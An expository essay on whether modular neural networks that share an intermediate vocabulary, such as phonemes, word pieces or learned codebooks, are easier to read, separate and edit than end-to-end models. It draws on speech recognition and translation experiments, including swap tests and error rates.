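# Are modular neural networks with a shared intermediate vocabulary easier to inspect and control than end-to-end models?

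## What is claimed for modules that share a vocabulary

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that training adjusts. Most current networks are end-to-end models, whose parts learn together from the final task alone, with no fixed format for what they pass to each other. A modular network consists of modules, parts that each have one job and that an engineer can examine, replace or remove separately. The point where one module hands its output to the next is an interface. In some modular networks, the messages at the interface use a shared vocabulary, a fixed set of symbols or concepts common to several modules. The symbols may be phonemes or pieces of words, or, in concept bottleneck models, named properties such as the colour of a bird's wing. Mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each word or word piece to a few of many small subnetworks, are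 modular in a looser sense, since the experts pass on vectors rather than symbols. Advocates of a shared vocabulary hold that it makes a network easier to read, diagnose and correct.

Speech recognition illustrates the difference well because engineers build the same recogniser both ways. In *Phonemes vs. Projectors*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) connected a speech encoder, which turns audio into a sequence of vectors, to a large language model through two different interfaces. For the first, they trained the encoder to output phonemes, the smallest units of sound that distinguish words in a language, and the language model to turn strings of phonemes into written text. For the second, they used a small network called a projector, which converts every five consecutive encoder vectors into one vector that the language model accepts as input. Training on pairs of audio and text, rather than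 a person, determined what each of those vectors represents.

Li and colleagues trained the projector first and then the language model. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (Magoshi, Sakai and Kawahara, 2026) compared a phoneme pipeline with a version in which all the parts finish their training together, which is closer to end-to-end training. The encoder in that version was still trained on phonemes first. Without this step, the output was meaningless, with close to 100% of the characters wrong.

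In the phoneme pipeline, a person can read the phoneme string that the language model receives. Suppose a Japanese speaker says *kaiki*, meaning "regression", and the transcript has the characters for a different *kaiki*, "recovery from illness", a real error reported by Magoshi and colleagues. If the phoneme string is right, the language model picked the wrong characters. If the string is wrong, the error arose earlier, in the step from sound to phonemes. The person can also correct the string and run the language model again.

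Older recognisers allowed a more lasting repair. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes them as combining a separately trained acoustic model, language model and pronunciation lexicon, a hand-curated table from phonemes to words. Someone could teach such a system a new surname by adding a line to the table. Curating the table also took work, and the survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) describes the later preference for a single compact network that relies on the data. The projector version has only vectors, with no table to edit or string to read.

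### Hidden vectors and the tools for reading them

Hidden vectors are the lists of numbers, often thousands long, that pass between the layers of a network. In a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, the main one is the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A single number in a hidden vector rarely means much by itself. One reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The meaning of the numbers also differs from one trained copy to the next. *LegoNN* (Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues, 2022), a paper on speech and translation models whose modules exchange probabilities over word pieces, notes that this can happen even when only the random seed changes.

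A probe is a small classifier trained to detect whether a concept can be read from a network's internal values. *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Belinkov, Ali and Glass, 2019) calls end-to-end recognisers more opaque than modular ones and uses probes to look for phonemes in them. The researchers ran a trained recogniser over recordings with a phoneme label on every short slice of audio, saved the vectors from each layer, and trained a separate classifier per layer to predict the label. Accuracy rose steadily through the recurrent layers and dropped at the last one, by a relative 5.5% on one English dataset. The drop was smaller for letters than for phonemes, which is consistent with the top layer representing spelling more than sound. The network had therefore formed something like the intermediate step of a modular pipeline, although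 it had not been explicitly trained to. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. The method also relied on a modular recogniser to produce the phoneme labels.

A sparse autoencoder does not need labels. Researchers train it on an already trained network to split the network's internal values into many features, only a few of them active at any moment. They then try to name each feature from the inputs that activate it. To find out whether a feature affects the output, they need an intervention, which means overwriting a value inside the model to see whether the output changes.

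### Modularity as a theory of design

*Enforcing Encoder-Decoder Modularity in Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Dalmia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2019) takes its definition of a module from Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who studied the computer industry. They define a module as a set of elements that depend strongly on one another and only weakly on elements elsewhere. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) distinguishes visible modules from hidden ones. Visible modules contain the design rules that all designers must follow for the parts to work together. Designers can change a hidden module without affecting decisions in the others, and can replace an early solution with a better one later. Clark and Baldwin value that freedom as a financial option and subtract the cost of creating the modular design, so modularity may not be worth it.

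Dalmia and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to neural networks by requiring modules to be independent and interchangeable, with a clear interface between them. The shared vocabulary serves as the design rule. But the borrowed theory supports only part of the claim. In *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, Baldwin and Clark (2006) list three purposes of modularising a system: to make complexity manageable, to enable parallel work and to accommodate future uncertainty. They do not list inspection, and if anything, a hidden module is useful because other people never have to open it.

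### The argument in four steps

Modules that share a vocabulary are said to be easier to inspect because designers choose the vocabulary, so they know before training begins what each message is supposed to mean. They don't have to train a probe to find out, for example, that a symbol stands for the sound *k*.

If the meanings of the messages are known, a person can check them against the truth and trace a fault to one module. *Advancing LLM-based phoneme-to-grapheme for multilingual speech recognition* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recogniser for ten languages that has a phoneme module and a spelling module, and reports the errors after each. The phoneme module got 4.06% of phonemes wrong in Kyrgyz and 5.42% in English, but after the spelling module, 10.07% of words were wrong in Kyrgyz and 8.26% in English. That points to the spelling module, which had 33 hours' worth of Kyrgyz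 examples and more than 2,200 of English. Dong and colleagues changed only that module's training, adding noisy phoneme strings and repeating the rarer languages more often, and Kyrgyz word errors fell to 3.97%.

For Swedish, it is harder to tell which module is at fault. The phoneme module got 11.33% of phonemes wrong, which could explain why the recogniser got 17.94% of words wrong, but an older type of decoder, with a pronunciation lexicon for each language, got only 5.06% of words wrong. A later module can correct many of an earlier module's mistakes, so it is partly a matter of choice which of the two to call faulty.

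Some diagnosis is also possible without an interface. Magoshi and colleagues sorted the wrong characters from their end-to-end recognisers by whether they sounded like the right ones. With ten hours of Chinese training audio, 13.2% of the substituted characters did, compared with 37.8% when the language model had first been trained to turn phonemes into text. This method needs only the transcript and the correct text. It shows the kind of error but not where in the network it arose.

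Next comes control. If a module receives nothing except the message, then a person who changes the message changes everything the module has to go on, and an engineer can install a better module as long as it keeps to the vocabulary. Li and colleagues write their phoneme pipeline as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\, p(y \mid h)$$

where $x$ is the audio, $h$ a phoneme string and $y$ the text. The term $p(y \mid h)$ does not contain $x$, so the audio can affect the text only through the phonemes. This guarantees the route and not the result: a language model may still turn a rare surname, correct in every phoneme, into a common word. There is a practical catch as well. The sum runs over many strings, and the most accurate setting pools the results from eight candidates, so a person who corrects one of them leaves seven in place. With a single string, word errors on clean English speech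 go up from 2.78% to 2.94%. That seems a small price for a message one can edit.

A person who learns the shared vocabulary can read the output of every model that uses it, whereas a probe or a sparse autoencoder fits only the trained copy it was made for. Dong and colleagues' phoneme module covers ten languages with one international alphabet, so a person who knows the alphabet can read the output for all ten. Because developers keep replacing their models, this may be where a shared vocabulary saves the most work. That benefit depends on the symbols meaning the same thing wherever they are used, and in these experiments most of the phoneme labels come from automatic tools. Magoshi and colleagues used different tools for different languages and suspect that the labels for Tatar and Urdu were worse than the rest.

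### Readable, separable, editable

The four steps rely on three properties that are easy to confuse, though each can hold without the other two. An interface is readable if a person can correctly understand its messages. Modules are separable if they keep working when someone replaces their partner with another that has the same interface. A swap test measures this by exchanging modules between separately trained models, without retraining, and comparing performance before and after. An interface is editable if a person can overwrite part of a message and get the intended change in the output.

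Take readability first. Some speech models have an extra output on the encoder, which engineers train to produce word pieces, while the decoder (the part that generates the final text) goes on using the encoder's hidden vectors. Anyone can read the word pieces. Overwriting them does nothing, because no later part of the model takes them as input. Nor can the modules change partners. When Dalmia and colleagues swapped encoders between two such models that differed only in their random seed, the word error rate went from 7.8% to 850.5%. (It can pass 100% because superfluous words count as errors.)

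A less obvious case is the "phoneme-first" recogniser that Magoshi and colleagues tested. It outputs a phoneme string and then the characters, as the pipeline appears to do, but the characters depend on both the phonemes $h$ and the audio vectors $Z$, as $p(y \mid h, Z)$. Correcting a phoneme therefore may not correct the text.

Modules can be separable even if people cannot read what passes between them. Suppose an engineer freezes an encoder and its projector, then adapts each of two language models to them. Either model will work with the projector, because both have learnt to interpret the same encoding. But the engineer still will not know which number in the projector's output to change to correct a word.

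An engineer can successfully edit a model's hidden vectors without understanding most of what they encode. Suppose the engineer averages a speech recogniser's hidden vectors over Dutch recordings and over German ones, subtracts the German average from the Dutch one, and adds the result to the vectors for a new recording, which moves the output from German spelling to Dutch. The engineer would understand the rest of the vector no better than before, and a copy of the model trained with another random seed would need a new edit.

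Even an interface with all three properties lets a person inspect a system at only one point. In Dong and colleagues' recogniser, the phoneme string passes from a network of 543 million parameters to one of about four billion. A person can't tell from a correct string which cues in the audio produced it, or from the string and transcript together why the language model output one of two words that sound alike rather than the other. Answering either question still requires probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions, as with any end-to-end model.

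### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A test of the claim should compare modular and end-to-end models with equal data, compute, and task performance, and people should spend equal effort interpreting each.

Two conflicting results on Tatar show how much the data matter. Li and colleagues found that phonemes nearly halved the word error rate, from 33.58% with a projector to 17.44%. In Magoshi and colleagues' experiment, the phoneme pipeline had a word error rate of 55.8%, compared with 41.6% for the end-to-end version. The encoders probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues used the same frozen encoder for both versions, but it had already been trained to output phonemes in ten languages, including Tatar. The phoneme version therefore started with a working interface, while the projector had to be trained on 20 hours of speech. Magoshi and colleagues started with a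 general speech encoder and had 8.3 hours of speech to train it to output Tatar phonemes. On English, with 960 hours of audio and an encoder already trained on phonemes for both versions, Li and colleagues' best phoneme interface and the projector had nearly equal error rates, at 2.78% and 2.85%.

Computing needs include training, running and model size. Li and colleagues' phoneme version took 5.83 hours to train on eight processors, compared with 9.25 hours for the projector, but it ran more slowly when it used eight candidate strings. Modular models also often have more parameters. To compensate for this in their translation experiments, the LegoNN researchers added six blocks to the ordinary model's encoder, and that model improved.

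Performance also has to be measured on inputs unlike those in training. Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernandez-Tejera (2019), in *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning*, built one network for sorting lists of digits and trained it both module by module and as a whole. Training by module was orders of magnitude faster, but the network trained as a whole generalized better to lists longer than any in training. The researchers suspect that the added noise and stricter output requirements in the modular training caused this difference, so the two regimes were not quite equal.

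Interpretation effort is the easiest of the four to forget. Linguists worked out the meanings of phonemes long ago, so comparing phonemes with hidden vectors that nobody has tried to interpret proves little. Researchers should apply a probe or a sparse autoencoder to the end-to-end model. The same people should then spend the same number of hours on each system with the same task, such as finding out why the recogniser fails on a certain accent and fixing it. The speech experiments described here measured recognition errors, but none measured how long a person took to find a fault.

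## Speech and translation models whose parts exchange word probabilities

A phoneme string records only the most probable sound at each point, even if the encoder gave that sound 51% and another 49%. This is why Li and colleagues did best when they pooled eight strings. Dalmia and colleagues (2019) built an encoder that instead outputs a probability for every word piece in a fixed vocabulary at each position in the recording, and the decoder writes the text from those probabilities alone. LegoNN (2022, revised 2023), by much of the same team, extends the method to translation and to models with three modules. Both papers report swap tests, so they give fairly direct evidence on whether a shared vocabulary makes modules separable.

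### Tying the probabilities to real words

An ordinary encoder outputs a hidden vector for each position. In the modular version, one more layer turns that vector into a score for each word piece, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The output then has the right form, but training still has to tie the number in the slot for *cat* to the word *cat*, even though a transcript does not show where in the recording each word occurs.

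Dalmia and colleagues used connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that Alex Graves and colleagues introduced in 2006. It adds a "blank" symbol to the vocabulary and accounts for every way of spreading the transcript over the available positions. Dong and colleagues, whose phoneme module also uses CTC, describe how to turn a row of symbols back into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks.

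Suppose the word is *no*, the units are single letters and the recording has three positions. Writing a dash for the blank, five rows produce the word: nno, noo, –no, n–o and no–. Suppose also that the encoder outputs these probabilities:

| Symbol | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The row n–o has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.224, and the five rows together have 0.629. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of that sum, here 0.46. In general,

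$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}} = -\log \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}(T,L)} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_t(z_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of positions, $L$ the correct sequence of units, $\mathcal{Z}(T,L)$ the set of rows that reduce to $L$, and $P_t(z_t)$ the probability that the encoder gives to symbol $z_t$ at position $t$. The encoder can lower this loss only by moving probability to rows that spell the right word. Training adds the CTC loss to the decoder's usual loss, which is low when the decoder gives the next correct word piece a high probability.

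The formula multiplies the probabilities from all positions together as if the positions were independent. The encoder's probabilities at one position depend on the recording, not on which symbols it gives high probability at other positions, so forming a plausible sentence from them is mostly the decoder's job.

### Two ways for the decoder to take them in

A decoder works with vectors, so it has to turn the probabilities back into vectors of its own. One way is a weighted average. The decoder has a learned vector $e_v$, an embedding, for each unit $v$ in the vocabulary, and it computes

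$$h_t = \sum_v P_t(v)\, e_v$$

At the first position in the example, the average is 0.7 times the vector for *n*, plus 0.1 times the vector for *o*, plus 0.2 times the vector for the blank. Because the average changes smoothly with the probabilities, training can pass corrections from the decoder's output back into the encoder.

The other way is to give the decoder a ranked list of the most probable units, here *n*, blank, *o*, without their probabilities. The list would be the same if *n* had a probability of 0.5. Corrections cannot pass back through a list, so the encoder learns from the CTC loss alone. In LegoNN, the list has ten entries at each position for speech and 200 for translation.

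A recording has many more positions than a written sentence with the same content, so a translation model's decoder reused for speech would receive far longer messages from the encoder than it received in training. LegoNN therefore gives the encoder a length controller. The controller starts with a chosen number of slots that contain only their position, and each slot collects information from the encoder's vectors through attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine vectors from different positions. Simple pooling can shorten a sequence only by a whole-number factor, while the length controller can shorten speech by a factor of 1.5. It also doubles the length of written sentences, because a translation is often longer than its source and CTC cannot output more units than there are positions.

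### Exchanging the encoders

Dalmia and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of recognisers on 300 hours of telephone conversations, using a different random seed for each recogniser in a pair, and then swapped their encoders without retraining. The table shows word error rates on the Switchboard test set.

| What the decoder receives | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors (the ordinary model) | 8.5% and 8.5% | 569.0% and 597.2% |
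| A ranked list of 20 word pieces | 8.4% and 8.6% | 8.6% and 8.5% |
| A weighted average | 8.7% and 8.8% | 9.0% and 8.6% |
| Logarithms of the probabilities | 8.0% and 8.0% | 61.4% and 55.2% |

With new encoders, the ordinary decoders produced long runs of words nobody had spoken, while the modular decoders' error rates hardly changed. In another pair with ranked lists, however, one decoder's error rate rose from 8.7% to 9.7%. Swapping encoders also worked between models of different designs. A decoder that reads a weighted average had an error rate of 8.4% with the encoder from a model that uses ranked lists.

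LegoNN repeated these tests with three random seeds and added a harder one, in which the researchers trained an encoder with the CTC loss alone and then connected it to a decoder it had not been trained with. Speech recognition still worked, but translation did less well. The ranked list was more robust than the weighted average, perhaps because two encoders' rankings are more likely to match than their exact probabilities.

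Two control experiments show that swapping parts successfully depends on both the CTC loss and a decoder that reads only the probabilities. In the first, described earlier, the encoder had a CTC output on the side but the decoder still read hidden vectors, and swapping ruined recognition. In the second, the LegoNN researchers kept the probabilities as the only message but removed the CTC loss. They measured English-German translation with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. With the CTC loss, swapping the encoder lowered the score from 29.2 to 28.7. Without it, the score fell from 29.2 to 0.0.

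I would not want to lose sight of that second pair of numbers.

Before the exchange, the two models translated equally well, and both passed their decoders what looked like probabilities over German word pieces. In the model without the CTC loss, those values had become an arbitrary code that only its own decoder could use. Having a vocabulary at the interface therefore doesn't show that the messages mean what their labels suggest, and neither does a good final score.

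### A decoder that read the tail

The last row of the table comes from a small change to the weighted average. Softmax gives most words in the vocabulary a probability close to zero, so Dalmia and colleagues tried giving the decoder the logarithms of the probabilities to let more information through. The word error rate fell to 8.0%, from 8.7% with the plain average, but it was about 60% after the encoders were swapped.

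Their explanation is that the decoder had come to rely on patterns in the tail of the distribution, among the units to which the encoder gave very low probabilities. Suppose one encoder gives an irrelevant word piece a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.0001. The difference of 0.0009 has almost no effect on a weighted average, but the natural logarithms are −6.9 and −9.2, a difference of 2.3. If the leading candidate's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a much more important change, its logarithm falls by only 0.6. A decoder that takes logarithms as input therefore receives a change almost four times as large for the irrelevant word piece as for the leading candidate, and nearly all of the vocabulary is in the tail.

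The algebra makes the result less surprising. If $s_t(v)$ is the score that the encoder's last layer gives to unit $v$, then

$$\log P_t(v) = s_t(v) - \log \sum_u e^{s_t(u)}$$

The second term is the same for every unit at a given position, and the scores are the hidden vector multiplied by a matrix. Taking logarithms undoes the softmax, so the decoder is almost reading the hidden vectors directly.

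When the researchers connected an encoder trained with a logarithm-reading decoder to a decoder that reads the plain average, the error rate was 8.7%, the same as that decoder achieved with its own encoder. When they connected the plain-average decoder's encoder to the logarithm-reading decoder, the error rate was 96.3%. The first encoder's probabilities were usable by any ordinary decoder, and only the logarithm-reading decoder depended on the tail.

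Someone who read the top candidates from that encoder would have found sensible English with an error rate of about 11%, slightly better than from the encoders in the weighted-average models. Those candidates would not have shown that the decoder was also using the rest of the message. This leakage, which the swap test exposed, therefore matters for inspection as much as for swapping.

### What the modularity cost

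On English-German translation, the ordinary model scored 28.3 BLEU, the modular model with a weighted average scored 27.5, and the modular model with ranked lists scored 26.9. The weighted-average model's loss of 0.8 BLEU is modest, given that the ordinary model had extra encoder blocks.

For speech, LegoNN reports no loss of accuracy, with 8.5% of words wrong for the ordinary model and 8.4% for the modular one. The comparison slightly favours the modular model, because its encoder was trained with the CTC loss and the ordinary model was not. In the 2019 experiments, ordinary recognisers with a CTC side output reached 7.8%, while the best modular ones that passed the swap test were at about 8.3%. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit from training on phonemes. Their projector, which passes only vectors, improved from 3.08% to 2.85% on clean English speech when the encoder had first learned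 to output groups of phonemes. Engineers can evidently get much of the accuracy that comes from training on a vocabulary without making the vocabulary the interface, and making it the interface added roughly half a percentage point of error in the 2019 experiments.

### One decoder for several tasks

The practical attraction of separable modules is that they can be reused. The LegoNN paper connected the decoder of a German-English translation model, trained on 7.4 million sentence pairs, to an encoder for Romanian, for which only 610,000 pairs were available. Without further training, the combination scored 35.0 BLEU, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary Romanian-English model and 30.7 for the Romanian encoder alone. Further training raised the score to 35.5.

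They then connected a German-English decoder to a speech encoder trained on 70 hours of debates in the European Parliament. Although the decoder had never received speech, it produced English transcripts with 18.4% of words wrong, the same as an ordinary recogniser trained on the debates. Further training reduced the error rate to 16.1%.

The ranked list worked well when encoders were swapped within a task, but it did badly when the decoder was borrowed from translation. With the list, that decoder got 22.8% of words wrong, compared with 19.5% for the speech encoder alone. The researchers point out that the list's length cannot change after training. The candidates ranked around tenth in a translation are also quite different from words that sound alike. So a decoder can work with a new encoder from the same task and still fail with one from another task.

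A third experiment combined three modules: a phoneme recogniser trained on the parliamentary debates; a pronunciation model that turns phonemes into word pieces, taken from a recogniser of TED talks; and a decoder from a German-English translation model.

| Modules | Word error rate on the debates |
|---|---|
| Phoneme recogniser and pronunciation model, both from TED talks | 26.7% |
| Phoneme recogniser from the debates, pronunciation model from TED talks | 20.5% |
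| The same two, with the translation decoder | 19.0% |
| The same three, after further training together | 14.8% |
| Ordinary recogniser trained on the debates | 18.4% |

The gains come partly from extra data. The ordinary recogniser was trained on only the 70 hours, while the combined model also used TED talks and millions of translated sentences. This advantage is fair, because the purpose of reusing modules is to draw on such data, but it does not show that a modular network learns better from the same examples. Further training gave the best results, but it also lets the modules adapt to each other again. The swap tests used models without this further training, so the improved modules may not work with other modules.

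Reuse also took planning, because the modules must share a vocabulary chosen in advance. For Romanian, the researchers built a vocabulary of 41,000 word pieces from the text of both translation tasks. For speech, they built a vocabulary of 2,000 word pieces from the transcripts of the recordings alone, and then trained the German-English model with it. Someone whose existing decoder used a different vocabulary would have had to start again. The researchers suggest choosing units with future tasks in mind. Phonemes are adequate if all the tasks involve speech, but translation works better with word pieces. Either choice discards the speaker's tone of voice and emotion, which a later module cannot recover.

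### Measuring each module separately

Researchers can measure the error rate of an encoder that outputs word pieces on its own, by taking the top candidate at each position, applying the merging rule and comparing the result with the transcript. In LegoNN's speech model, the encoder's output had a word error rate of 11.6% and the decoder's 8.4%, so the decoder removed more than a quarter of the errors. In translation, the encoder alone scored 18.4 BLEU and the whole model 27.5. Because they could score the encoder separately, the LegoNN researchers could conclude that its weakness was probably responsible for the loss of 0.8 BLEU, and that better methods of training translation encoders with CTC would reduce the loss.

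The three-module recogniser also makes it possible to diagnose errors by replacing one module at a time. Replacing only the TED system's phoneme recogniser with one trained on the debates lowered the error rate from 26.7% to 20.5%, so much of the system's difficulty lay in recognising phonemes in parliamentary speech. This method works only when the modules are separable.

A module's own error rate may not be a reliable guide to how much it contributes to the whole system. Dalmia and colleagues (2019) trained a better encoder separately and installed it in four finished recognisers. All four improved on CallHome, a harder set of telephone calls, but three got slightly worse on Switchboard. In one of those three, the encoder's own error rate fell from 12.2% to 11.2%, while the whole recogniser's rose from 8.7% to 8.9%. The Switchboard differences are small enough to be noise. However, the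 decoder had adapted to the old encoder's mistakes, and it may do no better with fewer mistakes of a different kind.

These diagnoses all rely on aggregate statistics, which help an engineer decide which module to give more data or parameters. Neither paper tested whether a person can find the cause of a single wrong sentence faster from the encoder's probabilities than from an ordinary recogniser and a probe.

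### Common representations without a vocabulary

Modules can also be separable when they communicate through a learned continuous space. Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2022), in *Multilingual Machine Translation*, built a translation system with a separate encoder and decoder for each of English, German, French and Spanish. The modules share no parameters and exchange ordinary hidden vectors. During training, each encoder works in turn with the decoders for the other languages, so it has to produce vectors that all of them can use.

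To add Russian, the researchers froze the English modules and trained a Russian encoder and decoder to work with them. This took a day, compared with a week to retrain a conventional system, in which all languages share one encoder and decoder. The new modules scored 27.5 BLEU from Russian to English, compared with 24.6 for the conventional system. The Russian encoder also worked with the Spanish decoder, although the researchers had never trained the two together, scoring 21.1 BLEU compared with 23.1.

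So modules can be exchanged without a shared vocabulary. Their compatibility is fragile, though, and depends on which modules trained together. When training used only language pairs that included English, translation to and from English worked, but every other direction failed. German to Spanish scored 0.32 BLEU. The German, French and Spanish encoders had exchanged vectors only with the English decoder, and the German, French and Spanish decoders only with the English encoder, so nothing in training required these two groups to use the same code. Adding the pairs that included German connected the groups, and Spanish to French rose from 0.33 to 26.9 BLEU, even though that pair was still untrained.

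With the CTC loss, the modules' shared vocabulary comes from outside the network. Two encoders that were never trained with a common module can still work with the same decoder, because both learned from text split into the same word pieces. In Escolano and colleagues' system, by contrast, each new module must be trained with an existing one, and a second system trained from scratch would presumably learn a different intermediate representation.

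Encoders can be compatible for translation without their vectors carrying the same meaning in every language. Escolano and colleagues trained a classifier on the English encoder's vectors to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then tested it on vectors from the other encoders. It was right 59.5% of the time in English and about 55% in German, French and Spanish. In Russian it was right only 38.9% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing, even though the decoders could translate quite well from the same Russian vectors.

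Mickus, Grönroos and colleagues (2024) present *MAMMOTH*, a toolkit for building translation systems of this kind, and argue that modularity helps with interpretability because one can easily tell which tasks a parameter contributes to. This is true, since a Swahili encoder is used only to translate from Swahili. But it is a much weaker property than a readable interface, because knowing which module is in use doesn't reveal what its messages mean.

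In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) examined how much a person can read from such vectors with some effort. They studied three language models that accept speech: SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal-Instruct. In each, an adapter does the same job as Li and colleagues' projector. For every vector the adapter passes on, the researchers looked up the nearest entry in the language model's table of word pieces. For a French sentence that means "he died in Osaka on Tuesday", the nearest entries included *him*, *die* and *Sunday*.

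In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, many vectors lay near English words with a related meaning, even when the speech was in another language. In Phi-4-Multimodal-Instruct, they more often lay near pieces that sound like the spoken word, such as *ari* for the French *mari*. The researchers suspect that the difference depends on whether the speech encoder had also learned to translate. Their method deciphered at most about half of the words, even under fairly lenient rules that counted a word as deciphered if more than half of its sounds appeared in the right order. That is more than one might expect from an interface that nobody designed to be read, but much less than the roughly 90% of words that a CTC encoder outputs correctly.

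### Later versions, up to large language models

In *Lego-Features*, Botros, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2023) at Google adapted the ranked list for recognisers that produce text while the user is still speaking. They left an existing encoder unchanged and trained a few layers on top of it with the CTC loss. At each position, these layers output the twelve most probable word pieces out of 4,096. Engineers can therefore add a modular interface to an end-to-end model they already have. When the researchers replaced the encoder with one from a separate training run, the error rate on voice searches stayed at 5.6%. The error rate of the original model, which passes hidden vectors instead, rose from 6.4% to 99%.

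The 5.6% error rate is close to the 5.5% obtained by taking the top candidate from the new layers without a decoder. The first module was already doing nearly the whole task, and a decoder that has little to add can more easily keep its accuracy after an exchange. A more powerful decoder, which processes the whole utterance before producing text, reached 5.1% with the twelve candidates and kept that error rate after the exchange.

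Botros and colleagues compared this with plain text, the most readable interface possible. In a two-pass recogniser, a fast first decoder writes several complete guesses at the sentence, and a second decoder uses them to write the final version. Replacing the first model with a retrained copy raised the error rate from 5.4% to 6.3%, even though the second decoder received only text. When the second decoder also received the audio vectors, the same replacement raised the error rate from 5.0% to 14.3%.

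The researchers suspect that the first decoder causes the problem. It chooses each word piece based on those it has already written, so two copies can develop different patterns in the alternatives they propose. CTC outputs should not have this problem, because each position is independent. Later results fit that explanation. *LegoSLM* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave a language model ten guesses from a CTC encoder. The language model removed about 12% of the errors with its original encoder and between 13% and 20% with three others. A readable message can thus contain patterns that a reader misses but that affect the next module, though this seems to depend on how the first module produces its text.

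LegoSLM applies the weighted average to large language models. Ma and colleagues trained a speech encoder to output probabilities over the 256,000 word pieces in the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters. They averaged Gemma's embeddings, using those probabilities as weights, and trained Gemma to transcribe speech from the result. With the encoder used in training, the system had a word error rate of 6.1% on English audiobooks. Replacing that encoder with each of three others, trained on other data, gave error rates of 6.7%, 7.2% and 8.1%. Some of the increase is because these encoders were weaker to begin with. When Gemma instead received vectors from a learned projection, the same replacements gave error rates between 165% and 219%.

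With its original encoder, however, the projection did better, at 5.5%. LegoSLM's error rate fell to 5.6% when the researchers divided the blank symbol's weight by 10,000 before computing the probabilities. Suppose the blank has a probability of 0.999 at some position and all the word pieces together have 0.001. After the adjustment, the word pieces have about 91% of the total, so the language model now receives mostly what used to be the tail. This should bring back some of the trouble with logarithms, and it did with the encoder trained on the smallest dataset, where the error rate rose from 8.1% to 8.8%. The adjustment helped slightly with the other two encoders. The trade-off between accuracy and separability remains, but it is far milder than in 2019.

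### Reading and changing the messages

A CTC encoder's top candidates form text that anyone can read, but the decoder also uses lower-ranked candidates. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemma only the top candidate at each position, the error rate rose from 5.6% to 7.0%. With ten candidates it was 5.8%, and with a hundred it was back to 5.6%. A person who reads only the top candidates therefore misses information that prevents about a fifth of the errors. To see everything the decoder uses, the person would have to look at dozens of candidates for each fraction of a second of audio. Each number in these interfaces has a known meaning, but nobody could take in the whole message at a glance, as one can with a phoneme string.

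Editing is harder still. To correct a word, someone would have to find its positions, choose new probabilities for its pieces and deal with the old candidates further down the list. The LegoNN paper mentions that ranked lists could let engineers add outside knowledge to the candidates, but it does not test this. No one in these experiments changed a particular word in the message and recorded how often the output changed as intended.

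One control at the interface, LegoSLM's temperature, has a measured effect. It is a number that divides the encoder's scores before the softmax. A temperature above one flattens the encoder's probabilities and gives the language model more influence, while a temperature below one sharpens them and gives the encoder more. The best value was 1.1 with a weak encoder and a well-trained language model, and about 0.6 with a strong encoder and a less well-trained language model. Adjusting the temperature is useful when the modules differ in quality, but it changes the balance for every word at once.

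The most specific edits come from an interface without any vocabulary. *SpeechSplice* (2026) describes correcting the pronunciation of chosen words in text-to-speech systems by replacing the encoder's hidden states. In systems with a separate encoder and decoder, correcting two words in a sentence worked as well as correcting one, with no detectable difference in any of eight test conditions. The decoder-only systems tested never produced the corrected word when there were two to correct. The clean separation between modules apparently made these edits possible, even though the vectors passed between them are unreadable.

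## Vocabularies that the network invents for itself

Word pieces and phonemes get their meaning from outside the network. Engineers can instead fix only the number of symbols and let training determine what each one stands for. This needs no labels, so it works inside a language model, where nobody has a list of the right intermediate concepts, but someone has to find out afterwards what the symbols mean.

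### Picking codes from a learned table

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, took trained transformers and forced some of their hidden vectors through a codebook, a table of learned vectors called codes. The network compares its hidden vector $a$ with every code $c_i$ by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\text{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|}$$

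It then adds up the $k$ most similar codes and passes on the sum in place of $a$. Suppose $k$ is 2, the hidden vector is (1.8, 1.2) and the table has four codes:

| Code | Vector | Similarity to (1.8, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.83 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.55 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.98 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −0.83 |

The network picks codes 3 and 1 and passes on (2, 1). A hidden vector of (2.1, 0.8) would select the same two codes, so the next layer would receive the same values for both inputs. Real codebooks had 10,000 codes by default. Selecting eight of them conveys at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers.

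A transformer's attention heads and its feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, both add their output to the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on the output of the heads, the blocks or both, just before it joins the stream. If only the heads have codebooks, the feed-forward blocks still add ordinary vectors, so later layers receive more than codes. *CodeUnlearn* (2024), which adapts the method to make a model forget chosen information, places a single codebook after the attention output has joined the stream, so nothing can bypass it. Performance dropped badly with one code per position, and the final design uses several.

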